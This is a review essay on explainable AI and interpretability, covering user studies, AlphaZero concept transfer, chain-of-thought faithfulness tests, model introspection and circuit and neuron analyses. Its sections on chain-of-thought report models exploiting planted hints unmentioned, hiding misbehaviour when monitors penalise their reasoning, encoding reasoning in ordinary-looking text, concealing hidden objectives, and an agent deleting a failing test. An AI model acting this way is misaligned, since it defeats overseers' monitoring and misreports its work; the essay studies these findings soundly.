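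The most likely reason is that the formula distracted people from the apartment. In the third experiment, 1,000 participants estimated all twelve prices before they knew there would be a model, and those who then saw the formula corrected the model's mistakes better than those who saw it in the earlier experiments. In the fourth, seeing the formula put people at almost no disadvantage if a note pointed out that the apartment was unusual. Too much detail also seems to have been harmful on ordinary apartments, where the people who saw all eight parts of the formula made the largest errors in the first two experiments.

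This result matters for interpretability because the formula was a complete and perfectly faithful explanation of the model, yet seeing it made a serious mistake harder for participants to catch. However, the participants were members of the public, and in the first three experiments they received a flat fee of $1.50 or $2.50 regardless of their answers. An experienced loan officer might notice the odd case without a note. The experiments show that transparency doesn't automatically improve oversight, but they don't show how experts would do with it.

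*Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations* (2020) reports an experiment in which people used lists of important inputs to pick the more accurate of two opaque models. Some lists had random importance scores, as a control. Other things being equal, the simplest way of producing a list worked best. The number of inputs on the list made no detectable difference, which casts doubt on the common assumption that shorter explanations are better.

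### How often researchers test explanations on people

For *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) worked with a librarian to count experiments that test explanations with people. Of the 18,254 papers they found on explainable AI, only 253 mentioned some kind of human testing in the title or abstract, and 128 of those (0.7% of all the papers) had done it.

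The true share is almost certainly higher. The search looked for phrases such as "user evaluation" and "human experiment" but not "user study", which is probably the most common name for this kind of research. It also couldn't find papers that describe their experiment only in the main text. Suh and colleagues answer that even if they had missed nine out of ten relevant papers, the share would be just 7%.

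A second count found a similar figure. *Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods* (Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to review 617 explainability papers from three leading machine-learning conferences in 2023 and 2024, and found user studies in 11%. This number is also rough, because the researchers checked only 25 of the model's answers and agreed with 88% of them. The count also left out conferences on human-computer interaction, where user studies are more common. An older survey of 300 papers from top conferences, cited by Suh and colleagues, found that one in five tested on users. By any of these counts, most papers that offer people an explanation don't test it on them.

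Many of the existing experiments are weak. Among the 128 papers, 13 didn't report how many people took part, and several relied on two or three experts. In some, participants were asked little more than whether they thought the method was explainable, which at best measures plausibility. Others compared the new explanation with an obviously bad one, such as one with grammatical errors.

Moshkovitz and colleagues also surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners about a recent project in which they had used an explanation method. Eighteen gave ease of use as a reason for choosing the method, and only 10 gave rigorous research. Eight either had not checked whether the explanations were faithful or had assumed they were. Fifteen said a main difficulty was not knowing how to check an explanation's quality. Yet 26 said the explanations had helped them moderately or significantly. They may be right,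 particularly about debugging, where an engineer can see whether the repair works. But people in Jacovi and Goldberg's imagined experiment with random highlights would also have reported that the highlights helped.

Moshkovitz and colleagues conclude that the field should put less effort into new methods and more into defining what an explanation is for and how to tell whether it succeeds. While 77% of the papers proposed new methods, only 11% formally defined their goal. They argue that deep learning could advance by trial and error, long before there was any theory of it, because everyone could see the error rates falling, and that explainability has no equivalent measure of progress. This seems right, and null models and user studies are two of the few candidates for such a measure.

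### Teaching AlphaZero's chess to grandmasters

A harder test of understanding is whether people can learn something from a model that no person knew before. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, tried this with Google DeepMind's chess program, which taught itself to play far better than any human. They looked for new ideas in its activations as follows:

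1. They collected positions in which two strong versions of AlphaZero preferred different moves, since these probably depend on something the program learned late.
2. They compared the activations along the line of play that AlphaZero chose with those along worse lines, and searched for a pattern that was stronger throughout the chosen line. Each such pattern was a candidate concept.
3. They trained an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero on positions that illustrate the concept, and kept the concept only if this helped it with new positions of the same type. This stage removed 97.6% of the candidates.
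4. They discarded another 27.1% of the remainder because the pattern was no more typical of AlphaZero's games than of games between human grandmasters.

Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then solved chess puzzles based on the surviving concepts. They studied AlphaZero's solutions, which came without names or descriptions of the concepts, and then tried new puzzles of the same types.

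| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Their combined score rose from 13 out of 52 (25%) to 24 out of 51 (47%). Scores rose on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on 3 and fell on 2.

One puzzle illustrates what they were learning. The grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square in the centre. AlphaZero first moved the bishop further, to provoke Black into advancing a pawn, and then retreated it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn advance slightly weakened Black's king, which allowed White to sacrifice the queen several moves later and come out ahead. Without the pawn advance, the same sacrifice would have lost the game.

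Schut and colleagues call the study a proof of concept, and it can't support much more than that. It had four participants and about four puzzles per concept in each round, and the second set of puzzles may have been easier. It also had no comparison group of grandmasters who studied other AlphaZero games. The study did include such a comparison for the weaker version of AlphaZero, which learned less from randomly chosen positions than from positions that illustrated a concept. The grandmasters may have learned only to look for stranger moves, although players at their level already do that.

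It is also unclear how much the grandmasters understood. A puzzle counted as solved if they found AlphaZero's move, but people can acquire a skill without being able to explain it. Their comments suggest they grasped some of the ideas, though Schut and colleagues warn that their own descriptions of the concepts may not fully capture them.

### Solutions that no physicist can follow

Physicists have to explain their methods to one another, so skill alone is not enough. In a book excerpt for *MIT Technology Review*, the reporter Grace Huckins describes the worry of Mario Krenn, who researches AI for physics at the University of Tübingen. According to a summary of the excerpt, Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Explores Whether Humans Can Understand What AI Learns* (2026), Krenn expects computers will probably soon find solutions in physics that physicists cannot understand. Krenn calls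 this the "dystopia of future science" and considers it unacceptable, since the goal of physics is to understand everything from first principles.

Spektrum's *KI entwirft Experimente, die kein Mensch mehr versteht* ("AI designs experiments that no human understands any more") describes an AI model that found a better design for gravitational-wave detectors, although nobody understands why the design works.

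More cases are likely, because AI has become very good at physics. *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution* (Kagan-Kans, 2026) describes a set of problems that physicists had solved but never published, each of which would take a leading expert about a day. In September the best models solved about 60% of them, and soon afterwards GPT-6 Astra solved nearly 90%. Physicists could follow these solutions because they had found the answers first, which won't be true of problems that only an AI has solved.

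Asimov Press' *The Legibility Problem* distinguishes this risk from the one that mechanistic interpretability addresses. Researchers might understand every circuit in a network without being able to follow the theory it produced, and the reverse is also possible. The AlphaZero study falls between the two because it used the network's activations to find knowledge about chess.

Been Kim of Google DeepMind, who worked on both the AlphaZero study and the 2018 saliency tests, now works mainly on transferring knowledge from networks to people. Huckins doubts that this approach will work as well in science, which has no obvious equivalent of the chess puzzle. Krenn thinks that new tools, perhaps AI systems themselves, could break an incomprehensible solution into pieces that a person can understand. These pieces would be another post-hoc explanation, so physicists would still have to check that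 they add up to the original solution.

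## Whether models report their own reasons correctly

A language model can explain its own answers in plain English, so the easiest way to find out why it gave one is to ask. In Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from 2024, for 36 + 59, and it answered 95. When they asked how it got there, it wrote that it had added the ones (6 + 9 = 15), carried the 1 and then added the tens.

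The researchers also traced the circuits active during the sum and found a different procedure. Some features combined "about 36" with "about 60" to get a rough total near 92. Others determined only the last digit, which is always 5 when a number ending in 6 is added to a number ending in 9. The closest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95. This procedure has no carrying step. The model's explanation was plausible, since it described the method schools teach, but apart from the 6 + 9 it was not faithful. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain sums by imitating people's explanations, but had to develop its own way of doing them.

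In this example the explanation came after the answer, so it couldn't have affected the answer. A chain of thought comes first and can affect the answer, but not always in the way it appears to. When Claude had to find the square root of 0.64, its written steps matched its internal ones, which included finding the square root of 64. The researchers then gave it a problem that involved multiplying the cosine of a large number by 5, and mentioned that they had got 4. The model, which can't easily calculate such a cosine, worked backwards from the 4 and wrote that the cosine was 0.8. When the researchers suggested a different answer, the working changed to match, whereas suggestions didn't change the result for the square root. Someone reading only the text would have no reason to trust one calculation more than the other.

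The circuit tracing is itself a post-hoc explanation, and Anthropic says it captures only a fraction of the model's computation. It also took researchers a few hours to trace even a prompt of a few dozen words. Most tests of self-reports therefore use only the text.

### Planting a hint

The most common test gives the model a reason to change its answer and checks whether its reasoning mentions that reason. Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic used it in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). It has four steps:

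1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer, for example A.
2. Ask the same question again, but add a hint that points to another option, such as a remark that a professor favours C.
3. Keep the case only if the answer changes to C, since this suggests that the hint influenced the model.
4. Read the reasoning from the second run and check whether it acknowledges the hint.

If the hint changes 40 answers and the reasoning acknowledges it in 10 of those cases, the score is 25%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 25% and DeepSeek-R1 scored 39%. Both were leading reasoning models in early 2025, trained to write long chains of thought before answering. Reasoning that left out the hint was typically longer than reasoning that acknowledged it, so a detailed chain of thought is not necessarily more faithful.

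*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) repeated the experiment on 12 models with public weights, using 498 questions. The hints changed 10,276 answers, and the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of these cases. This rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Model size explained little of the variation. Two models, both with 32 billion parameters, had rates of 56.3% and 81.0%.

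The type of hint made a large difference:

| What the hint claimed | Changed answers where the reasoning acknowledged it |
|---|---|
| The model chose this option in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 53.9% |
| Data attached to the question list this as the answer | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% |
| Someone got this answer by unauthorised access to the answer key | 79.4% |

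These percentages depend heavily on how researchers run the test. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's version, almost twice its score in the earlier study. Young offers three likely reasons: the new hints were more explicit, the model may have been updated, and the new scoring accepted a broader range of acknowledgements.

Scoring is difficult because a chain of thought can mention a hint without presenting it as a reason. For example, it might mention that a professor favours C, then go through three paragraphs of chemistry and conclude that the answer is C. Young scored every case in two ways. The first method began with a search for phrases such as "professor believes" and counted any match as an acknowledgement. The second asked a language model whether the reasoning relied on the hint. For the professor hint, the acknowledgement rate was 97.3% by the first method and 53.9% by the second.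 The second is closer to what a reader needs to know, but it is still a judgement about the text, not a measurement of what caused the answer.

Some of the changed answers may also have nothing to do with the hint, because Young ran each question only once with each hint and once without. Young used each type of hint in 5,976 runs, and the claim about an earlier conversation changed only 650 answers. If 2% of the 5,976 answers would have switched to the hinted option anyway, the hint didn't cause about 120 of those 650 changes, and leaving it out of the reasoning was correct in those cases. The score of 35.5% could therefore be too low. Such changes matter less for the hint about unauthorised access, which changed 3,232 answers.

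Omissions were far more common in the final answer, which is all most people read. A keyword search found the hint in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but only 28.6% of the final answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. Young interprets the gap as systematic suppression, though a short answer naturally leaves out much of the reasoning behind it. Either way, a borrower who received only the final answer would usually not learn about the influence, even when the lender could find it in the chain of thought.

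A hint test can show that a model's explanation omits an influence the researchers planted, but it can't show that the explanation is complete. A model that scored 100% would have mentioned all five or six planted influences, and it could still omit others.

### Contradictory answers to ordinary questions

Planted hints are artificial, so researchers have also looked for unfaithful reasoning in answers to ordinary questions. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) asked 15 models pairs of questions such as "Is X south of Y?" and "Is Y south of X?". They removed ambiguous pairs, so that answering "no" to both would be a contradiction.

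One pair compared the Ajay River in India with the Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. When asked whether the river was south of the salt flat, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash reasoned that India is in the northern hemisphere and Argentina in the southern, and correctly answered "no". When asked whether the salt flat was south of the river, it reasoned that places on different continents can't meaningfully be south of one another, and incorrectly answered "no" again. It answered "no" to the first question in 198 of 200 attempts and to the second in 126 of 200. Each argument looks reasonable alone, but the model didn't apply the same standard to both questions, and neither argument mentions a tendency to answer "no".

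The researchers asked each question ten times and counted a pair as unfaithful only if accuracy on the two versions differed by at least 50 percentage points, the model leaned towards "yes" or "no" on that type of question, and the errors were in that direction. Of 4,834 pairs, 13.5% were unfaithful for GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024. The rate was 0.37% for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.04%, or two pairs, for Claude 3.7 Sonnet when it reasoned before answering.

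Claude 3.7 Sonnet therefore did almost perfectly on this test, but acknowledged only a quarter of the hints that influenced it. The results are compatible because the percentages have different denominators. Arcuschin and colleagues divided by all pairs, including the many where no bias affected the answer, while the hint study counted only answers that a known influence had changed. The low figure from Arcuschin and colleagues shows that this kind of contradiction is rare in the better models, but not how often their reasoning omits a bias when there is one.

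Some contradictions also have a less worrying possible explanation. Different wording may lead a model to recall different facts, such as two release dates for the same film, and then reason faithfully from each. This can't explain the cases where the model cited the same facts both times but argued differently, which made up 18% of the unfaithful pairs for the typical model.

The same paper found unfaithful reasoning in mathematics. One competition problem is to find every whole number *n* for which the equation 2*a*ⁿ + 3*b*ⁿ = 4*c*ⁿ has a solution in positive whole numbers. The only such number is *n* = 1. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, answering without its extended reasoning, tried one set of numbers for *n* = 2, which failed. It then wrote that "careful examination" had ruled out every larger value, and gave the correct answer. In a separate conversation, the same model classified this step as invalid.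 The answer must have come from a guess, from memory or from computation that the text doesn't show, rather than from the written argument.

Arcuschin and colleagues conclude that a chain of thought is more useful for rejecting an answer than for certifying one. A false step is a good reason to doubt the answer, but a reader who finds none learns much less, because the text may leave out what determined the answer.

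### Unfaithful or only incomplete

*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) makes the broadest argument against treating written reasoning as an explanation. It sets four conditions for a faithful chain of thought. Each step must matter, so that replacing it with its opposite would change the answer. The answer must depend on the stated reasoning and not on some other factor. The text must disclose every critical cause, though not every internal calculation. The reasoning must also be sound. This last condition is questionable, because a faithful report of a mistaken calculation has to include the mistake, and the paper concedes that soundness is not strictly required.

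Models sometimes break these conditions even when they answer correctly. In one of the paper's examples, a model calculates the perimeter of a right-angled triangle with sides of 5 and 12. It writes that the third side is 16, but later uses the correct value of 13 without comment and gets the correct total of 30. Using 16 would have given 33, so the model must have found 13 in a way that its written steps don't show.

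The paper suggests that this happens because a network can work towards an answer by several routes at once, while text presents one step after another. For 24 ÷ 3, a model may recall the answer, recognise a line of the multiplication table and calculate the result at the same time. A written explanation typically describes only one of these routes. If this is the main cause, omissions should persist in larger models, but the evidence for this cause comes mostly from small models.

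Parallel routes also complicate another common test, in which researchers delete a step from the reasoning and see whether the answer changes. If the answer stays the same, the step may have been irrelevant, or the model may have reached the answer by another route. If the answer changes, the step may have mattered, or the edited text may have been so unlike the model's own writing that the model behaved unpredictably. Researchers do not yet have a reliable way to tell these possibilities apart.

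Many researchers nevertheless rely on chains of thought as explanations. Barez and colleagues used a language model to classify 1,000 papers on the technique from 2024 and 2025 and found that 21.7% depended on the written reasoning being a true account of the model's computation. That share did not fall over the period. Among the 35 medical papers, it was 40%.

Zaman and Srivastava, in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, reply that hint tests confuse unfaithful explanations with incomplete ones. Any text short enough to read must leave out most of what happens in a network, so leaving out the hint doesn't make the rest false. In some models, more than half of the chains of thought that failed the hint test passed other tests of faithfulness. Allowing models to reason at greater length also made them mention hints much more often, in up to 90% of cases in some settings.

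They also found that a hint can influence a model's answer through the written reasoning without being mentioned in it. For example, a professor's opinion might lead a model to write three arguments for C, which then lead it to answer C. The arguments did cause the answer, but the reader doesn't know why the model wrote arguments for C and none for A.

Zaman and Srivastava are right that a hint's absence from the chain of thought doesn't prove the written steps had no effect, and the distinction between faithful and complete explanations is useful. But it may make little difference to someone who has to act on the explanation. If a borrower is refused a loan and given three true statements about their finances, but isn't told that an employee's note suggested refusal, they still can't contest the real reason. Barez and colleagues accept that hint tests can overstate unfaithfulness, but consider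 any notable amount of it dangerous. The two sides mostly agree about the facts, and neither claims that chains of thought are always faithful or never useful.

### When a task needs written steps

Written reasoning is most informative when the model can't do the task without it. A language model performs a fixed number of layers of computation for each word it writes. A calculation that needs more steps has to continue over many words, and the model can use its own text to store intermediate results. If it multiplies two long numbers this way, changing a digit in the written working will usually change the answer. The survey by Barez and colleagues cites evidence from 2026 that explanations may be more faithful when a task requires reasoning. The hint experiments are an unfavourable case because a model can copy an answer from the question without writing any steps.

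This gives safety researchers a reason to read chains of thought even though they are unreliable as explanations. A person or a second model can monitor the text without a full account of the computation. For example, if an AI agent writes that it will delete a failing test so that its code appears to work, the monitor can stop the agent without knowing why it chose that plan.

Models may also mention harmful influences more often than harmless ones. Young reports an experiment by Cornish and Rogers with 445 logic puzzles, in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. Hints that involved breaking rules also had the highest scores in Young's own results. This pattern helps a monitor looking for misconduct, but it makes models' reports less useful for learning the ordinary reasons for a decision.

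Even when a model needs its written reasoning to reach an answer, a person reading that reasoning may miss its real content. Young reports that Roger and Greenblatt showed language models can encode reasoning in text that looks ordinary to a human reader.

### How training changes the written reasoning

Training can also make written reasoning less informative. If developers penalise a model whenever its reasoning mentions a shortcut, such as writing code that passes a test without doing the task, the model can avoid the penalty by taking fewer shortcuts or by writing about them less. Training rewards both, and someone who monitored only the text couldn't tell which had happened.

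Barez and colleagues cite an experiment in which Baker and colleagues rewarded models for reasoning that a monitor approved of. The models continued to misbehave but learned to hide it by producing harmless-looking reasoning. A developer who uses chains of thought to detect a fault therefore can't safely use them as a training signal to remove it.

Models can also leave out their real reasons when their text isn't penalized. In the 2025 hint study, Yanda Chen's team also trained models in settings where following a hint earned a higher score. The models learned to exploit the hints, but mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time. Training that rewarded only correct answers at first made the reasoning somewhat more faithful, but the improvement levelled off.

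More capable models may also need to write down less of their reasoning. Claude Mythos 5.2, a 2026 model from Anthropic, solves more problems than earlier models without writing out its reasoning. The chains of thought of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra are less *monitorable* than its predecessor's, meaning that readers are less able to tell from them what the model is doing. Neither finding shows that the newer models' written reasoning is false more often. But the best argument for trusting written reasoning is that the model couldn't have reached the answer without it, and that argument applies to fewer tasks as models improve.

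### Reports about a model's own activations

The addition example suggests that models have no access to their own computation and repeat people's written descriptions of their own. Jack Lindsey tested this in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Anthropic's *Transformer Circuits Thread*, October 2025). Lindsey recorded the pattern of activations that represents a concept, added it to the model's activations during an unrelated conversation, and asked whether the model noticed an injected thought and what it was about. Nothing in the conversation mentioned the concept, so a correct reply had to depend on the activations.

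Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named the concept in only about 20% of trials, even with the best choice of layer and strength. When Lindsey injected nothing, the model almost never reported an injected thought. This is evidence of some introspection, because imitation of human text can't explain how the model named the right concept. But the test concerns a single artificial pattern, which is much simpler than the chain of causes behind a decision.

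Later work has found that this ability is fragile. The survey by Barez and colleagues cites experiments by Hahami and colleagues (2026), in which models seemed much better or worse at introspection depending on how the researchers phrased the question. The models may also tend to confirm whatever the question suggests. If so, an auditor who asks "Did the applicant's age affect your decision?" may get a "yes" because of the wording.

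Developers can train models to give better reports. In several studies that the survey describes, models trained this way reported their hidden objectives with high accuracy. These results suggest that some of today's failures come from how developers train models rather than from a fixed limit. However, researchers could score the reports only because they already knew the objectives, and the same training might not work for an objective that nobody knows about.

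The survey recommends treating a self-report as a hypothesis and testing it with other evidence. If a lender's model writes that it refused an applicant because of late payments, the lender can remove the late payments from the application and run the model again. If the model writes that it ignored the postcode, the lender can change the postcode. Researchers with access to the model's internals can alter the activations that represent the supposed reason. They can also rephrase the question to see whether the explanation stays the same.

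Such tests can check a reason that the model names or that someone thinks to ask about. The survey concludes that self-reports alone can't establish that a model has no hidden objective. A model that had learned to conceal such an objective would deny having one, just as a model without one would.

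## Studies of the internal workings of large language models

Researchers can look for a model's reasons in its activations instead of relying on the model's own account of them. So far they have explained only a small part of what any large language model does. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku answered individual prompts, and gained "satisfying insight" for about a quarter of those they tried. Since then researchers have learned to interpret more of a model's parts, either one neuron at a time or by translating activations into sentences, but they have made less progress in explaining how those parts work together.

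### From a prompt to a diagram

One of the simplest cases is the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which Claude completes with "Austin". The model might first identify Texas and then find its capital, or it might have memorised a link between Dallas and Austin. The answer is the same either way, so only the internal steps can show which happened. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, describe how to look for them:

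1. Train a second network to imitate the original's neurons with more readable features. A language model alternates between attention layers, which move information between words, and layers of neurons, which process the information at each word. The second network, a *cross-layer transcoder*, receives what enters each layer of neurons and learns to reproduce what comes out. Training penalises it for errors and for using many features at once. The largest version for Haiku had 30 million features, with about 235 active at each word.
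2. Label the features. For each one, researchers read the passages where it is most active and choose a name, such as "Texas".
3. Build a replacement model for this prompt by putting the features in place of the neurons. The features don't reproduce the original activations exactly, so the researchers add an error term wherever the two differ. They also copy the original's attention patterns, which determine the words it takes information from, and hold them fixed.
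4. Trace an *attribution graph*, which is a diagram of how much each active feature contributes to later features and to the answer. Software removes the minor contributions, and researchers group features with similar meanings by hand.
5. Change some of these features in the original model and check whether the answer changes as the diagram predicts.

A sparse autoencoder, which only reconstructs activations, would be less suitable for the first step. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, explain that its features are typically mixtures of very many neurons, each with its own non-linear function, so circuits built from them can become unmanageably large. A transcoder's features replace the layer's computation, so the contribution of one feature to another is a simple product. Suppose "Texas" has an activation of 3 and its connection to "say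 Austin" has a weight of 0.5. Its contribution is then 3 × 0.5 = 1.5. If "say a capital" contributes 1.0 and an error term contributes 0.5, the total is 3.0, of which half came from "Texas" and a sixth, the error term, is unexplained.

The real graph contained the two-step route through "Texas". It also showed direct connections from "Dallas" to "Austin", so the model used a memorised shortcut as well.

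After settling the features' names and groups, Lindsey and colleagues tested the two-step route on Claude itself. When they suppressed the "Dallas" features, "Texas" weakened, "say a capital" hardly changed, and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed "say a capital", the model stopped naming capitals. They also ran the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas and recorded the "California" features. When they substituted these for the "Texas" features in the original prompt, the model answered "Sacramento".

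This is good evidence that Claude can use the state as an intermediate step, but weaker evidence of how much that step matters in a normal run. To suppress a group, the researchers set its activations to a negative multiple of their usual value, which is a much larger change than switching it off. When they tried the same swap with places that aren't US states, they sometimes needed an even larger change.

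The method has also revealed steps that could not be inferred from the model's output. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Claude completed the couplet with a line ending in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the end of the first line, before the model began the second. Suppressing the "rabbit" feature at that point made the model end the second line with "habit" instead. Lindsey and colleagues found features for a planned rhyme in about half of the poems they examined. In the others, the model may not have planned, or the transcoder may have had no feature for the planned word.

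### Where the diagrams fail

Each attribution graph explains a single word of output. Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of connections, and the number grows with the length of the prompt. After software removes the minor ones, hundreds of features and tens of thousands of connections often remain. An experienced researcher usually needs one to two hours to understand a graph overall, plus time for tests. At that rate, analyzing a 300-word letter refusing a loan would take 300 to 600 hours and produce no useful result for most of the words.

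The error terms are a more basic problem. Haiku's largest transcoder had a reconstruction error of 21.7%, and the error terms make up the difference. They have no names and no inputs, so researchers can't trace an answer back any further than an error term. In one test, Claude refused a request for password-stealing software that was written with scrambled spelling and capital letters. Nearly everything in the graph at the scrambled words was an error term, and the researchers couldn't identify what had triggered the refusal.

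Using more features reduces the error, but by less each time, and makes the features narrower. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude completes with the word "during" and looked for a feature that was active in all of them. They found none, because each feature covered only some of the contexts in which the word occurs. Larger transcoders had less general features. Capturing more of the computation therefore requires dividing it into more pieces, which someone has to put back together by hand.

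The graphs also leave out how attention works. In one example, Claude answered B to a question about when the Second World War ended, with 1776, 1945 and 1865 as options A, B and C. In the graph, this answer came mainly from a feature for text that follows "(b)". The graph didn't show how the model had recognised 1945 as the right year, because that depended on the attention patterns, which the method copies without explaining. The researchers then found three features that seem to mark the correct answer, but they could only guess at the rest of the mechanism.

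The graph also leaves out inactive features. Claude has "can't answer" features that are active by default and that familiar names suppress. If Claude invents a fact about someone whose name is only slightly familiar, part of the reason is that these features were off, but the graph won't include them unless a researcher already suspects that they matter. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that finding nothing wrong with a model using their method would be only very modest evidence that the model was safe.

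### Why a replacement model may compute differently

The transcoder learns to match the original's activations, but it can do that without following the same steps. Even if it matched them perfectly on the training texts, the two networks could behave differently on other text. When Ameisen and colleagues ran a replacement model without error terms for a small 18-layer language model, it predicted the same next word as the original for 50% of prompts. They had excluded prompts the original got wrong and the easiest ones, where it was at least 80% confident. Adding the error terms raises the agreement to 100% by construction, so this isn't evidence that the replacement works like the original.

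In one case the researchers could see how a difference might arise. They gave the small model the analogy "Zagreb is to Croatia as Copenhagen is to", written in symbols. With a separate transcoder for each layer, the graph contained a chain of seven "Copenhagen" features, each activating the next. The cross-layer transcoder replaced this chain with features in the first layer that send their output directly to later layers. This graph is much easier to read. But if the original model does strengthen "Copenhagen" layer by layer, intervening halfway through would weaken the answer, and the shorter graph could not predict this because it omits the intermediate steps.

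To measure such differences, the researchers made the same change in both models and compared the effects. One layer later, the effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means they point in the same direction. The discrepancies then grew with each layer, especially in the size of the effects. For pairs of features, the influence shown in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of removing the earlier feature. The graphs are therefore a reasonable guide to which features most affect which others, but they are unreliable for predicting how much a change will alter something many layers later.

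The tests on individual prompts were also less strict than they could have been. The researchers usually changed a group of features at once, tried several layers, and used the layer where the effect was largest. They checked the direction of the effect but not its exact size. Since different internal steps can produce the same output, more than one diagram may pass such a coarse test.

### The return to neurons

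Studying a model's own neurons requires no replacement for them and introduces no reconstruction error. Most of the field had given up on this approach because the neurons seemed unreadable. In 2023 Anthropic rated how interpretable the neurons of a small one-layer language model were on a scale from 0 to 14, and the typical neuron scored 0 because the rater couldn't think of any explanation for it. That same year, OpenAI researchers could interpret about 1.7% of the neurons they studied.

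Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that part of the problem was that earlier comparisons used the output of a layer of neurons, which mixes the contributions of all its neurons. When they used each neuron's activation separately, the circuits became about a hundred times smaller. A better method for estimating each neuron's contribution removed the remaining gap with sparse autoencoders.

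The main test used sentences such as "The parents…", which Llama 3.1 8B should continue with "are" and not "is". When the activations of all other neurons were replaced with averages, the most important neurons, about 200 of them, were enough to preserve nearly all of the model's preference for the right verb.

They also repeated the Dallas experiment. Software found 257 neurons that mattered to the answer "Austin", and the researchers picked out 23 whose descriptions were especially meaningful. These fell into the same six groups that Anthropic had found, including "Texas" and "say a capital". Suppressing "Texas" made the model name the capitals of other states. Altering any group except "state" changed the model's top answer. For most of 50 similar questions, changing a single "say a capital" neuron made the model name the state instead of its capital.

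A different model and a different method gave the same intermediate steps, so the steps are unlikely to be an artifact of the transcoder. However, the researchers knew the earlier result when they chose the 23 neurons, and the simplified account omits the other 234.

### The dispute over superposition

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argues that researchers were wrong to use superposition to explain why some neurons respond to unrelated concepts. If networks make unrelated concepts share neurons because they have too few neurons, smaller networks should have more of these mixed neurons. Cammarata trained versions of the image network InceptionV1 across a 300-fold range of sizes and found the neurons readable in all of them. The smaller networks had coarser neurons, such as one for many kinds of car, where the larger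 networks had several more specific ones.

The original InceptionV1 did have an almost unreadable last layer. Cammarata attributes this to the network's design, because ordinary improvements to the architecture made 99–100% of the neurons in that layer easy to interpret without adding neurons or changing the data. Cammarata also withdraws a famous piece of evidence for superposition. In 2019, Cammarata and Chris Olah found a circuit in which a car feature seemed to spread into neurons for dogs. They interpreted this as the network storing the car feature among unrelated concepts so that later neurons could recover it, but Cammarata now says that no later neuron reads that combination.

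Other neurons seem to respond to unrelated things because they acquired their responses by association during training. One neuron in a language model first responded to the letters "iy", then to "diy", and finally to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw the neuron only after training might think these responses were unrelated.

For the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neuron poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. A pole is the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation, so a neuron that means one thing when positive and another when negative counts as two poles with one job each. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and acknowledges that these estimates are uncertain. They depend on what counts as one job and on how weak an activation has to be before the researcher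 ignores it. For example, one neuron's strong activations are about the *Titanic*, while its weak ones include other voyages and steam engines.

Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) supplied more systematic evidence in November in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each word to only a few of its groups of neurons, called experts. To find out how many neurons matter at once, they first set the weakest 92.2% of the experts' activations to zero at each word, and the model's loss rose by only 2.9%. If the loss was 2.0, this would lower the typical probability of the correct next word by about 6%, though the damage could be much greater than this average on a few kinds of text.

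The researchers then traced which earlier parts of the network activate each neuron and which later parts use its output, and grouped the results into distinct roles. Most neurons had a single role, or one that mattered far more than the rest. A neuron for Colorado, for example, also had a rare role involving tornadoes.

Finally, AI agents ran experiments on the neurons and wrote a short description of each. To score the descriptions, the researchers gave them to a language model that had to predict how the neurons behave:

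| Task, using only the description | Result |
|---|---|
| Decide whether the neuron will respond to a passage, with random text for comparison | 95% correct |
| Predict the neuron's strong activations word by word, to replace the real ones | Repaired 73% of the repairable damage from switching the neuron off |
| Write text that activates the neuron | Activations stronger than any in a collection of 10 billion words and word fragments |

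These are much better tests than asking whether a description sounds right. The text-writing task is especially demanding because a description based on a coincidence in the data would probably fail it. The 95% figure is less impressive because random text is an easy comparison. The description "Colorado" would separate most passages about Colorado from random ones even if the neuron responded to every western state. The 73% figure applies only to strong activations, which are the easiest to describe.

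Goodfire sells interpretability products, so it benefits if people believe that neural networks can be understood. But Arora's team works at Transluce and Stanford University and published first. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) at Anthropic also found that neurons are easier to interpret than earlier work assumed.

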